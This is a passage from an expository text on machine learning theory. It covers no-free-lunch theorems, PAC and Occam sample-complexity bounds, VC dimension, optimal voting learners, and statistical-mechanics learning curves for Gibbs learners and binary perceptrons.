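Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. A learner has tasted six of the eight kinds and has to predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible ways to label those two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, exactly one right under two labellings, and both wrong under the remaining one, so its average error is 1/2. This holds for any labels on the first six kinds, so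 the average error over all 256 ways to label the eight kinds is also 1/2.

The theorem applies even to methods that look absurd, such as anti-cross-validation. *Cross-validation* chooses between algorithms by testing each one on a held-back part of the training data and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation instead keeps the one with the most errors. Averaged over all targets, the two methods do equally well on unseen instances.

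The weighted lamp learner is no exception. Its 89% is a reasonable probability if "and" rules are as common as its prior implies. But if the manufacturer chose one of the 256 labellings at random for each panel, the lamp would light with only A on in half of the panels that fit the four examples.

Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the no-free-lunch theorem formalises Goodman's riddle, although machine-learning researchers usually connect it with Hume's older doubts about whether we can justify induction at all. In the proof, each target that a learner predicts well has a "grue" version with the same training labels and the opposite labels elsewhere, which the learner predicts equally badly. Lauc's reading seems right about this construction, but weighting all targets equally is an extra assumption, and most of the criticism is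 about that assumption.

### Objections to the uniform average

If all labellings are equally likely, each unseen instance is equally likely to have either label, whatever the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Rao and colleagues made this point in 1995, describing such a world as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". No algorithm therefore has an advantage over any other there.

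Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the uniform distribution over targets is a tool for comparing algorithms, not a recommended assumption. Pointing out that real targets are not uniformly distributed doesn't justify an algorithm, because a non-uniform distribution could favour anti-cross-validation. Anyone defending an algorithm has to argue that the actual distribution suits it. Wolpert also proves a version of the theorem that averages over all possible distributions of targets, and no algorithm does better than another on that average either.

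Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this only raises the same problem again, since Wolpert now has to explain why all distributions should count equally. They also doubt that learning problems come from any objective distribution. They conclude that Wolpert hasn't justified the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. They defend the weaker claim that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly on some target on which another algorithm does well. This follows from the theorem without any assumption about which targets are common. If an algorithm's average error is 1/2, its error must be at least 1/2 on some target, and a program that always outputs that target makes no mistakes on it.

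Some researchers have proposed a single preference for all problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues that a universal bias, based on the theory of how far a computer program can compress data, would succeed in every interesting domain. Wolpert objects that such work simply assumes a particular prior. That is true, but every learner that predicts anything new must assume something, so the disagreement is over whether one assumption can work for every domain.

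Sterkenburg and Grünwald think we should stop asking for an algorithm that performs well given only data. Many standard methods take a hypothesis class as a second input, and we can judge them by how well they do relative to that class. The proof of the unanimity rule gives this kind of guarantee, because it holds for any class that contains the target.

A guarantee of this kind can be informative even if the labels might be random. Suppose coin tosses decide all 32 labels in the five-feature problem, and a learner sees 20 of them. Each "and" rule fits all 20 with probability 1/2²⁰, so the chance that at least one of the 243 rules fits is at most 243/2²⁰, or about 1 in 4,300. A learner that considers only "and" rules will almost always find that none fits, so it will rarely be misled. Wolpert objects that such calculations average over data sets the learner might have seen, when it has seen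 only one. If a rule did fit all 20 random labels, it would still have an even chance of being wrong on each of the other 12.

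## How many examples make every consistent hypothesis accurate?

The coin-toss calculation worked because there were only 243 "and" rules, so it was unlikely that any of them would fit 20 random labels by chance. The same reasoning gives a guarantee when the labels are correct and the target is in the class. A hypothesis with a large generalisation error is unlikely to fit many random examples. If the class is small enough, probably none of its bad hypotheses will fit them all, and every hypothesis left in the version space will be accurate.

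To make this exact, let ε (epsilon) be the largest error we will accept, and let δ (delta) be the largest chance we will accept that the examples leave a hypothesis with an error above ε in the version space. Leslie Valiant introduced this standard in 1984, and it came to be called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in which "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. It is less demanding than Mitchell's approach, which, as Haussler noted in 1989, aims to identify the target exactly or else describe every rule that fits.

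Suppose the class H is finite and contains |H| hypotheses, and the learner sees m independent random examples.

1. Take one hypothesis whose error is above ε. It labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it labels all m correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.
3. There are at most |H| such hypotheses. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of these hypotheses survives is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m.
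4. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this chance is at most |H|e^(−εm).
5. We want |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

*Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides for Mitchell's textbook, calls a version space *ε-exhausted* once every hypothesis in it has an error below ε. The slides credit the theorem to Haussler's *Quantifying Inductive Bias* (1988), but the calculation is older. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) give the same proof in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* and trace the result to their own earlier work and to Vladimir Vapnik's.

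The proof doesn't depend on how the learner picks its hypothesis. The guarantee covers any hypothesis in the class that fits all m examples, whether the program found it by searching well, searching badly or guessing.

### "And" rules over ten features

With ten yes/no features instead of five, the number of "and" rules rises from 243 to |H| = 3¹⁰ = 59,049. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (10.99 + 3.00)/0.1 = 139.8, so 140 examples are enough. The table shows how this number changes.

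| Features | Rules in the class | ε | δ | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 140 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 186 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 280 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.05 | 250 |

Halving the acceptable error doubles the number of examples needed, but reducing the chance of failure by a factor of a hundred requires only 46 more. Adding ten features makes the class 59,049 times larger and requires 110 more examples, because the bound grows with the logarithm of |H|.

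Although the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, it is still too large to be useful for the class that contains every labelling. Ten binary features give 1,024 instances and 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings, for which the bound is about 7,100 examples. That is seven times the number of instances, so a lookup table would be enough.

The 140 examples are enough for any target in the class and any distribution over instances, but a particular case may need far fewer. Suppose the target is "feature 1 is present" and all 1,024 instances are equally likely. A consistent rule can include a condition on one of the other nine features only if that feature had the same value in every positive example. With k positive examples, the probability of this is 2 × (1/2)^k, which averages to 2 × (3/4)^m over the possible numbers of positive examples among m. After 21 examples, the chance that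 it happens for any of the nine features is at most 4.3%. If it doesn't happen, the only consistent rules are the target and "always", and a single negative example eliminates "always". So 21 examples have a more than 95% chance of leaving only the target.

Haussler's *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* explains that plotting the error such a bound allows against the number of examples gives, at best, an upper envelope that lies above the learning curves for every target and every distribution. Haussler concludes that the basic theory is not good for predicting the learning curves seen in experiments, but that some variants come closer, such as those that assume a particular distribution over instances or a prior over targets.

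δ is the probability, before anyone draws the examples, that at least one bad hypothesis will be consistent with all of them. If all 140 examples turn out to be the same instance, the learner still knows hardly anything. The theorem implies only that such a data set is unlikely when it would fail to rule out a bad hypothesis.

### Unequal weights and short descriptions

Step 3 adds up |H| equal chances of survival, but the chances don't have to be equal. We can give each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data, and then set a separate error limit for each one:

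ε(h) = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m

Each hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h) and an error limit ε(h) = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m. If the error of h is above ε(h), then h fits all m examples with probability at most e^(−ε(h)m), which equals P(h)δ. The prior probabilities add up to 1, so the probability that any hypothesis fits the data while exceeding its own limit is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent h has an error of at most ε(h). This result, the *Occam bound*, reduces to Haussler's bound when every P(h) is 1/|H|.

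The prior doesn't have to describe how targets arise. The bound holds even if the target is the hypothesis with the lowest prior. But the prior must be fixed before the learner sees the data, since otherwise the learner could find a rule that fits and then assign that rule a prior probability of 1.

With the ten features, a rule can have from zero to ten conditions. We might split the prior equally among these eleven possibilities, then split each share equally among the rules with that number of conditions. A rule with two conditions has a prior of 1/1,980, and if it fits 140 examples, its error limit is 7.6%. A rule with seven conditions has a prior of 1/168,960 and a limit of 10.7% for the same number of examples. Both limits were 10% under equal weights, so this prior improves the guarantee for short rules and slightly weakens it for some longer rules.

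Weights also let the learner keep every labelling in the class. Suppose the 59,049 "and" rules share half the prior equally, and all the other labellings share the other half. An "and" rule that fits 140 examples now has an error limit of 10.5%, because halving its prior adds only (ln 2)/140 to the limit. The limits for the other labellings are far above 100%, so the learner gets a useful guarantee only if it chooses an "and" rule. Mitchell's pairing still holds, so half of the consistent labellings give the wrong answer on any unseen instance.

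We can get a prior from a code. If we write each hypothesis as a string of bits, so that no string is the beginning of another, then by Kraft's inequality the values of 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, where L is the length of a string. We can therefore use 2^(−L) as the weight of each hypothesis. Its error limit is then (0.69L + ln(1/δ))/m, which is lower for hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

Blumer and colleagues showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest consistent hypothesis is enough for PAC learning. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* presents the result in terms of compression. Writing down m yes/no labels takes m bits. Anyone who has the instances and a consistent hypothesis can work out the labels, so a hypothesis described in fewer than m bits compresses them. If 100 bits are enough to describe a rule that fits 10,000 examples,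 its error limit is 0.7% for δ = 0.05. A lookup table for the ten features uses 11 bits per example, ten for the features and one for the label. Its limit never falls below 0.69 × 11, or about 7.6, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The description only has to be fairly short. This is fortunate, because finding the shortest consistent "and" rule is NP-hard. In 1986 Haussler used bounds of this general kind to compare different ways of choosing a rule. For 1,000 features and a target with three conditions, the counting bound with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives these figures:

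| What the learner returns | Conditions in the rule | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| any consistent rule | up to 1,000 | about 11,000 |
| a rule found by the greedy method | up to 22 | about 1,200 |
| the shortest consistent rule | up to 3 | about 240 |

The greedy method runs quickly and needs about five times as many examples as the ideal search, but the learner that accepts any consistent rule needs about 46 times as many.

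*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes some writers' view that such results prove Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler theories. The objection seems right, because the proof uses length only as a way of counting. At most 2^L hypotheses can have descriptions of L bits, so few hypotheses have short ones, and a small group has few chances to fit the data by luck. If we assigned the shortest strings to the most convoluted rules, the bound would favour those instead, but it would be of little use because they would probably not fit the data. A code is helpful when a rule with a short string does fit, and no theorem guarantees that one will.

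### A threshold on a line

Neither bound works for a class of rules like "yes if the temperature is at least t", where t can be any real number. The class is easy to learn, but it contains infinitely many rules, and too many to give each a positive weight.

The version space here is the gap between the warmest negative example and the coldest positive one, since any threshold in that gap fits the data. Suppose temperature varies continuously and the true threshold is 20 degrees. We can mark off a stretch just below 20 that contains a fraction ε of all temperatures drawn, and another just above it. If at least one example falls in each stretch, the gap lies within the two stretches, so no consistent threshold can have an error above ε. All m examples miss a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)^m, so the chance of failure is at most 2e^(−εm). (If less than ε of the distribution lies on one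 side of 20, no threshold on that side can have an error above ε.) For ε = 0.1 and a failure chance of δ = 0.05, 37 examples are enough.

Blumer and colleagues use a similar argument for rectangles. In their example, a man of "medium build" weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. The learner returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, which always lies inside the true one and so can be wrong only near the four edges. They mark off a strip with a probability of ε/4 along each edge and ask for an example in every strip. This takes (4/ε)ln(4/δ) examples, or 176 for the usual ε and δ. The argument works only for the smallest rectangle, because a looser one that also fits the data could extend beyond the true one, and the strips don't rule that out.

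### Counting labellings instead of hypotheses

Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a general method that covers every consistent hypothesis. Two thresholds that give the same answers on all the examples are interchangeable for that data. The infinitely many thresholds produce only m + 1 different labellings of m different temperatures, one for each place where the answers can switch from no to yes. A class's *growth function* is the largest number of labellings it can produce on any m inputs.

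A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way. The *VC dimension*, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold can label the colder of two temperatures yes and the warmer one no. For intervals on a line it is 2, because an interval that contains the outer two of three points must contain the middle one. It is 4 for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, and n + 1 for half-spaces in n dimensions. A finite class H has a VC dimension of at most log₂|H|, because it takes 2^d hypotheses to label d inputs in every way.

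Once m is larger than d, the growth function stops doubling with each new input. It is at most (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718, so it grows like a power of m. Intervals can label 20 points in 211 of the 1,048,576 possible ways.

We can't simply put the growth function in place of |H| in Haussler's proof, because two hypotheses that agree on the training examples may have very different errors elsewhere. The proof gets round this with an imaginary second set of examples:

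1. Imagine drawing another m examples that the learner never sees. If some hypothesis with an error above ε fits the first set, it will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second. For m large enough compared with 1/ε, the chance of this is at least 1/2.
2. It is therefore enough to bound the chance that some hypothesis makes no mistakes on the first set and at least εm/2 on the second. The chance we want is at most twice as large.
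3. Put all 2m examples into one pool and split it in half at random. This gives the same distribution as drawing the two sets separately.
4. Fix one labelling of the pool that contains at least εm/2 mistakes. The chance that all the mistakes land in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2), since each mistake has at most an even chance of doing so, given that the earlier ones did.
5. The class produces at most (2em/d)^d labellings of the pool. Adding up their chances and doubling the sum gives at most 2(2em/d)^d × 2^(−εm/2).

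The last factor shrinks exponentially as m grows, while the number of labellings grows only like a power of m. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound in the form used in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015): with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent hypothesis has error at most (2/m)(d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)). Up to a constant factor, the number of examples needed is (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

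The VC bound's generality makes it looser for thresholds, where the formula gives 322 examples and the direct argument gave 37. For some finite classes, it can still require fewer examples than a bound based on the number of hypotheses. Blumer and colleagues consider linear classifiers on n yes/no features. The logarithm of the number of such classifiers grows like n², but their VC dimension is at most n + 1, so the VC bound requires far fewer examples when n is large.

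A finite VC dimension is also necessary if we want one sample size to work for every distribution. Suppose a class shatters a set of inputs, and only those inputs occur. The class contains every labelling of them, so Mitchell's pairing applies and the learner has no basis for predicting the labels of inputs it hasn't seen. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, no fixed number of examples is enough. For a class of finite VC dimension d, we can refine this argument by putting most of the probability on one input and spreading the rest over the others. This shows that any learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples in the worst case.

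The linear classifiers that Theisen and colleagues trained to distinguish 0s from 1s have 784 weights and a VC dimension of 784. By the formula, guaranteeing 90% accuracy would take about 160,000 images, more than twice as many as MNIST contains. With the 350 images they used, the formula guarantees nothing. No useful guarantee could cover every consistent classifier, because they found one that got almost every test image wrong. But nearly all the others would get at least 95% right, and the formula doesn't reflect this. The same problem arises with neural networks, because their VC dimension is typically at least about as large as their number of weights, and many have more weights than training examples and can even fit random labels.

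### Why a vote can do better

In the worst case, any learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. The guarantee for consistent hypotheses multiplies d by an extra factor of ln(1/ε). For decades nobody knew whether a better learner could avoid this factor.

Some consistent learners can't avoid the logarithmic factor. Suppose a factory makes a million kinds of part, none of them defective, and the hypothesis class contains every set of at most ten kinds that could be defective. Its VC dimension is 10. The learner inspects parts drawn at random, with each kind equally likely, and then declares ten kinds it hasn't seen to be defective, which is consistent with the data. After nine million inspections about 123 kinds are still unseen, so the learner still makes ten mistakes. It makes fewer only when fewer than ten kinds are unseen, which takes about 11.5 million inspections. The logarithm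 arises because the last few kinds take so long to turn up.

Suppose we divide the nine million inspections into three equal batches, train the same learner on each, and let the three hypotheses vote. Each batch lacks about 5% of the kinds, and the hypothesis trained on it wrongly names ten of those. The vote is wrong only on a kind that at least two hypotheses name. A hypothesis can name only kinds missing from its own batch, so it names any particular kind with a probability of at most 5%. Because the batches are independent, any two hypotheses share at most 5% of ten mistakes, or half a mistake, on average. There are three pairs of hypotheses, so the vote makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average instead of ten. The vote improves on the single learner because the hypotheses' mistakes rarely coincide, even though each hypothesis is trained on only a third of the data and is no more accurate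 than that learner.

In this example, a less perverse learner could say that nothing is defective. That option disappears if every hypothesis must name exactly ten defective kinds and the ten truly defective kinds never reach the inspection line. A learner that must return a hypothesis from the class then has to name ten unseen kinds, and it cannot tell the defective ones from about 123 good ones. A vote can name fewer than ten, because the majority of three hypotheses needn't belong to the class. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, note that in general every learner confined to the class falls short of the best possible rate.

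Hans Simon showed in 2015 that voting reduces the logarithm to a factor that grows extremely slowly, and Hanneke then removed that factor altogether. The key step in Hanneke's proof involves a classifier h and a separate set of examples not used to train it. If h has a large error, many of those examples fall where h is wrong. Any hypothesis that fits them must be accurate on most of that region, so it will seldom make the same mistakes as h. Hanneke's algorithm uses this idea repeatedly on overlapping subsets of the data, and with m examples it trains about m^0.79 voters.

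Later work found simpler votes with the same rate. *Bagging*, which Leo Breiman proposed in 1996, draws random samples with replacement from the training data, trains a hypothesis on each and takes a majority vote. In *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, Larsen (2022) proved that 18 ln(2m/δ) such samples are enough. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 233 voters, against roughly 1,500 for Hanneke's method. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) combines the optimal error with bounds on the computing time for training and classifying new examples.

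The three-batch vote is simpler still. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that its average error is optimal, and conjectured that it also achieves the optimal error bound with probability 1 − δ, a stronger guarantee. They also showed that Simon's version, which trains the three voters on the first third, the first two thirds and all of the data, can't reach the optimal rate for some classes, even though two of its voters see more examples. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026). Rawal had first found a longer proof, and the published one grew out of an argument that the language model GPT-5.5 Pro produced from the two researchers' outline of the main ideas.

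These results settle how the number of examples grows as ε shrinks, but the proven constants are too large to be useful in practice. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and δ = 0.05, the ordinary bound guarantees that any consistent hypothesis has an error of at most 10% after about 2,100 examples. Hanneke's theorem guarantees the same error for the vote after about 286,000 examples. The theorem for three voters has a constant of ten million and requires 1.3 billion examples.

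## How accurate is a typical consistent hypothesis?

Haussler's bound and the VC bound cover even the worst consistent hypothesis. To study the typical case, theorists use the *Gibbs learner*, which draws one hypothesis at random from the version space, in proportion to the prior, and predicts with it. Its expected error is the average error of the hypotheses in the version space. The learner is named after the Gibbs distribution in statistical physics. Applied to learning, that distribution makes a hypothesis less likely the more training errors it has, and at zero temperature it includes only hypotheses with no training errors.

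Another learner, the *prior-weighted vote*, uses the whole version space. For each new instance, it adds up the prior probabilities of the consistent hypotheses that predict yes, does the same for those that predict no, and outputs the prediction with the larger total.

### One random hypothesis or a vote

If the target is drawn at random from the prior, then given the data, each consistent hypothesis is the target with probability proportional to its prior probability. The Gibbs learner picks its hypothesis with the same probabilities, so the target and the pick are independent draws from the same distribution.

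For a new instance, let p be the share of the version space, by volume, whose hypotheses classify it as positive. The majority vote is wrong if the target is in the minority, which has probability min(p, 1 − p). The Gibbs learner is wrong if its randomly drawn hypothesis disagrees with the target, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The larger of p and 1 − p is between 1/2 and 1, so 2p(1 − p) is between one and two times min(p, 1 − p). This holds for every instance, so the Gibbs learner's average error is at least the vote's and at most twice the vote's.

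In the lamp problem where nine in ten switches are live, the rule "A and B" had nine times the weight of "B" after four examples. On the two settings where these rules disagree, the vote is wrong with probability 10% and the Gibbs learner with probability 18%. Averaged over all eight settings, their error rates are 2.5% and 4.5%.

If the target is not drawn from the prior, the Gibbs learner can do far worse than the vote. Suppose that hypotheses with 40% of the volume are wrong on each instance, and that these hypotheses vary from instance to instance. The vote then makes no mistakes, while the Gibbs learner has an error of 40%. The vote's error is still at most twice the Gibbs learner's for any target, because the vote is wrong only where hypotheses with at least half of the volume are wrong, and there the Gibbs learner is wrong at least half the time.

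*Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, calculates the errors of the vote and the Gibbs learner for linear classifiers with d weights, where the target and the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. Under assumptions common in statistical mechanics, and for m much larger than d, the vote's error is about 0.44d/m and the Gibbs learner's is about 0.62d/m. With 50 weights and 1,000 examples, these errors are about 2.2% and 3.1%. The VC bound for the same case, with δ = 0.05, guarantees only that no consistent classifier has an error above 69%.

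### A learning curve from the spread of errors

A hypothesis with error e fits m random examples with probability (1 − e)^m. Haussler's worst-case bound treats every bad hypothesis as if its error were exactly ε, although most of them may be much worse than that and so disappear much sooner. We can do better by grouping the hypotheses by their actual error. Let ρ(e) be the density of prior probability at error e before any data arrive. After m examples, each group keeps on average a share (1 − e)^m of its volume, so the average error of the version space is roughly

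mean error ≈ ∫ e(1 − e)^m ρ(e) de / ∫ (1 − e)^m ρ(e) de

The denominator is the expected volume of the version space, and the numerator is the same volume with each part weighted by its error.

If ρ is uniform between 0 and 1, the numerator is 1/((m + 1)(m + 2)) and the denominator is 1/(m + 1), so the mean error is 1/(m + 2). The mean error falls to 1% after 98 examples.

Suppose the class contains one perfect hypothesis and a million that are right half the time, all with equal weight. The numerator is proportional to 1,000,000 × (1/2)^m × 1/2, and the denominator to 1 + 1,000,000 × (1/2)^m.

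| Examples | Mean error, uniform density | Mean error, one perfect hypothesis and a million guessers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.4995 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| 30 | 0.031 | 0.0005 |

In the second case, the learner seems to make no progress over the first ten examples, although each one eliminates about half of the remaining guessers. About a thousand guessers are left after ten examples, so a consistent hypothesis drawn at random is almost always one of them. At around 20 examples, the expected number of guessers falls below one and the error drops sharply.

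With many examples, the mean error of a consistent hypothesis depends only on the density of hypotheses near zero error. If there is a gap between the perfect hypotheses and the next best ones, the mean error eventually falls exponentially with the number of examples, m. If the density continues down to zero error, the mean error falls more slowly. For a density proportional to e^(k−1) near zero, where e is the error, the mean error is about k/m, so a class with few nearly perfect hypotheses (a large k) takes longer to learn.

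### What happens when the survivors are alike

The formula divides one average by another, but the Gibbs learner's true mean error is the average of a ratio, because each training set leaves its own version space with its own mean error. Physicists call the formula an *annealed approximation*. It ignores how the volume of the version space varies between training sets, and that variation depends on how similar the hypotheses are.

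If the million guessers make independent mistakes, the number left after 20 examples varies a little around 0.95, and the true mean error is 0.18 instead of 0.24. If they are instead a million copies of one rule, they all survive 20 examples with a probability of about one in a million, and otherwise none do, so the true mean error is about one in two million. The expected number of survivors is still 0.95, because the rare training sets that eliminate none of the copies leave a million survivors each. This extreme case is less artificial than it looks, because many settings of a neural network's weights can compute the same function.

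The problem is milder for linear classifiers. The share of them with error below e is proportional to e^(d−1) when e is small, so the formula gives a mean error of about d/m, compared with 0.62d/m from the more careful calculation.

That calculation averages the logarithm of the volume, so a few training sets with enormous version spaces can't dominate the result. It is usually done with the *replica method*, which physicists developed for disordered magnets and which had no general proof for decades. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) studied both this exact treatment and the annealed approximation. An earlier paper by Seung and co-workers, *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, compared approximate results with simulations of two networks with discrete weights. The approximations were accurate at high temperatures, where the learner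 tolerates many training errors, but only qualitatively correct at low temperatures. The Gibbs learner is at the low-temperature end because it tolerates no training errors.

### Early experiments with small networks

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, examined every network in an ensemble of small networks instead of sampling from it. The weights were binary, so the number of networks was finite, and the task was a simple Boolean function, with yes/no inputs and outputs. They computed the networks' average accuracy as a function of the number of training examples, and concluded that this learning curve depends only on how accuracy is distributed over the ensemble before training. The distribution could therefore be used to predict how well a network would learn a task before it was trained.

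It is reasonable to claim that the learning curve depends solely on the distribution of accuracy when the volume of the version space varies little from one training set to another, but not in general. A million independent guessers and a million identical ones have the same distribution of accuracy but very different learning curves.

Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, tested whether trained networks followed an exponential curve or the 1/m curve of the worst-case bounds. In the first of two pairs of tasks, networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units learned either a majority rule (whether more than half of the binary inputs are 1) or its counterpart for real numbers (whether 50 numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 25). Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks at each of many training-set sizes from 40 to 500, and tested each network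 on 2,048 new examples.

To judge the fits, they added realistic noise to each fitted curve and checked how often the artificial data fitted worse than the real data. For the binary majority rule, this happened in 40% of the artificial sets under an exponential curve but only 6% under a 1/m curve. For the real-valued rule, it happened in 14% under the exponential and 40% under 1/m. So the exponential fitted the binary task better and 1/m fitted the real-valued task better, although the networks had the same number of weights.

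The second pair of tasks had one more binary input, and the correct answer was whether this input disagreed with the majority or threshold rule for the other 25. For networks with three hidden units, the error on the real-valued version again fell at a rate of about 1/m. On the binary version it appeared to fall exponentially, but the test with artificial data was inconclusive.

All four curves were below the worst-case bounds. The two real-valued curves were within a roughly constant factor of one of the bounds, so that bound described their shape well despite being a worst-case result.

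The experiments fit the idea that a gap in the errors produces exponential learning, but they don't confirm it. In their first checks on the majority task, Cohn and Tesauro found no gap, since there were networks with very small errors. They suggested that training might avoid these nearly perfect networks. The networks in the experiments also came from ordinary training, whereas the theory is about random draws from the version space.

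### A sudden jump to perfect generalisation

The clearest case of a gap is the *binary perceptron*, a linear classifier whose N weights are each +1 or −1. One such perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and the Gibbs learner draws a student at random from all the binary perceptrons that fit those labels.

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, give a simple way to see why learning is sudden here. Suppose the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. A student that differs from the teacher in a fraction f of its weights then has an error of

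e = arccos(1 − 2f)/π

The number of such students is about exp(N × H(f)), where H(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f). After αN examples, the expected number still consistent is about exp(N × [H(f) + α ln(1 − e)]). This number grows exponentially with N if the bracket is positive and shrinks towards zero if it is negative. The table shows the value of α at which the bracket changes sign for each group.

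| Weights that differ from the teacher | Error | Examples per weight needed to eliminate the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 14% | 1.28 |
| 15% | 25% | 1.45 |
| 30% | 37% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The last wrong students to be eliminated have an error of about 25%. Students that differ from the teacher in half their weights are by far the most numerous, but they make so many mistakes that they are eliminated early. Students that differ in 1% of their weights make fewer mistakes, but there are comparatively few of them. When the 25% group is eliminated, no wrong students with smaller errors remain, so the bound on the error drops from about 25% straight to zero at 1.448 examples per weight.

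The jump to zero error requires discrete weights. With 10,000 binary weights, changing just one gives an error of 0.64%, so a student with one wrong weight would get more than 90 of 14,500 examples wrong on average. A continuous weight can be off by an arbitrarily small amount, so some incorrect hypotheses are always accurate enough to fit all the examples. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) found that the error falls as 1/m when the training error varies smoothly with continuous weights, and can jump to zero when the weights are discrete.

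For a typical training set, the jump comes earlier than 1.448 examples per weight. Haussler and colleagues report that replica calculations put it at 1.245 for the Gibbs learner, and that computer enumerations with up to 32 weights were consistent with this. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that the replica formula is correct for a broad family of models, and used it to obtain a slightly different value, 1.249. Their theorem also determines how closely a random draw from the version space resembles the teacher, so it applies directly to the Gibbs learner. For a prior that mixes zeros with continuous weights, the same theory gives a smooth curve.

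Between about 1.25 and 1.448 examples per weight, a random consistent student almost always matches the teacher in nearly every weight, yet the expected number of wrong students is enormous. In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin proved that for inputs of +1s and −1s, this expected number grows exponentially with N up to 1.448 examples per weight and vanishes above it. As with the million copies of one rule, a few unlucky training sets leave so many similar wrong students that they dominate the average. Baum and Lyuu had earlier proved perfect generalisation at 2.0821 examples per weight in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*.

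Finding the teacher can still be hard. Barbier and colleagues analysed approximate message passing, a fast algorithm that repeatedly refines an estimate of each weight, and found that it generalises perfectly only above about 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data contain enough information to identify the teacher, but in 2017 the researchers knew of no efficient method for doing so and tended to think that none existed. The Gibbs learner is useful for analysis here whether or not anyone can run it.

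### Making the group-by-group count rigorous

Haussler and colleagues used the grouping to prove a theorem by bounding only the expected number of bad survivors instead of the ratio. Suppose a finite class has Q(e) hypotheses with error e. The chance that any hypothesis with error above some limit survives m examples is at most the sum of Q(e)(1 − e)^m over all errors above that limit. If this sum is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every consistent hypothesis has an error within the limit. The bound still holds when hypotheses are similar, but it can be loose.

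A panel with forty dummy switches and a lamp that is always lit shows how much this can gain. If each switch is on half the time, an "and" rule with i conditions predicts a lit lamp with probability 2^(−i), so it is consistent with m examples with probability 2^(−im). There are "40 choose i" such rules. Summing their probabilities over all i from 1 to 40 gives (1 + 2^(−m))^40 − 1, which is 4% for m = 10, so ten examples leave only "always" with a probability of at least 95%. The counting bound requires 62 examples because it uses the smallest possible error for a wrong rule, 1/2, for all trillion rules.

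The result depends on the target as well as the hypothesis class. For a lamp that never lights, rules with many conditions are almost always right, so they take many examples to eliminate. Haussler and colleagues' bound then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples, with no jump. For the binary perceptron, the curve is the same for every target, because every target has the same number of other hypotheses at each distance from it.

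The researchers describe large problems using the *thermodynamic limit*, which physicists use for matter made of vast numbers of particles. Here, the number of examples and the number of parameters grow together at a fixed ratio α of examples to parameters. At each error e, the researchers compare the suitably scaled logarithm of the number of hypotheses with −α ln(1 − e), which measures how strongly the data count against hypotheses with that error. The largest e at which the two are equal is the bound on the error. As α grows, this crossing point moves towards zero, and it jumps whenever it passes a peak in the number of hypotheses. A class with several peaks can therefore produce a learning curve with several sudden drops. A small peak may cause no drop if its hypotheses disappear before those of a larger peak at a higher error.

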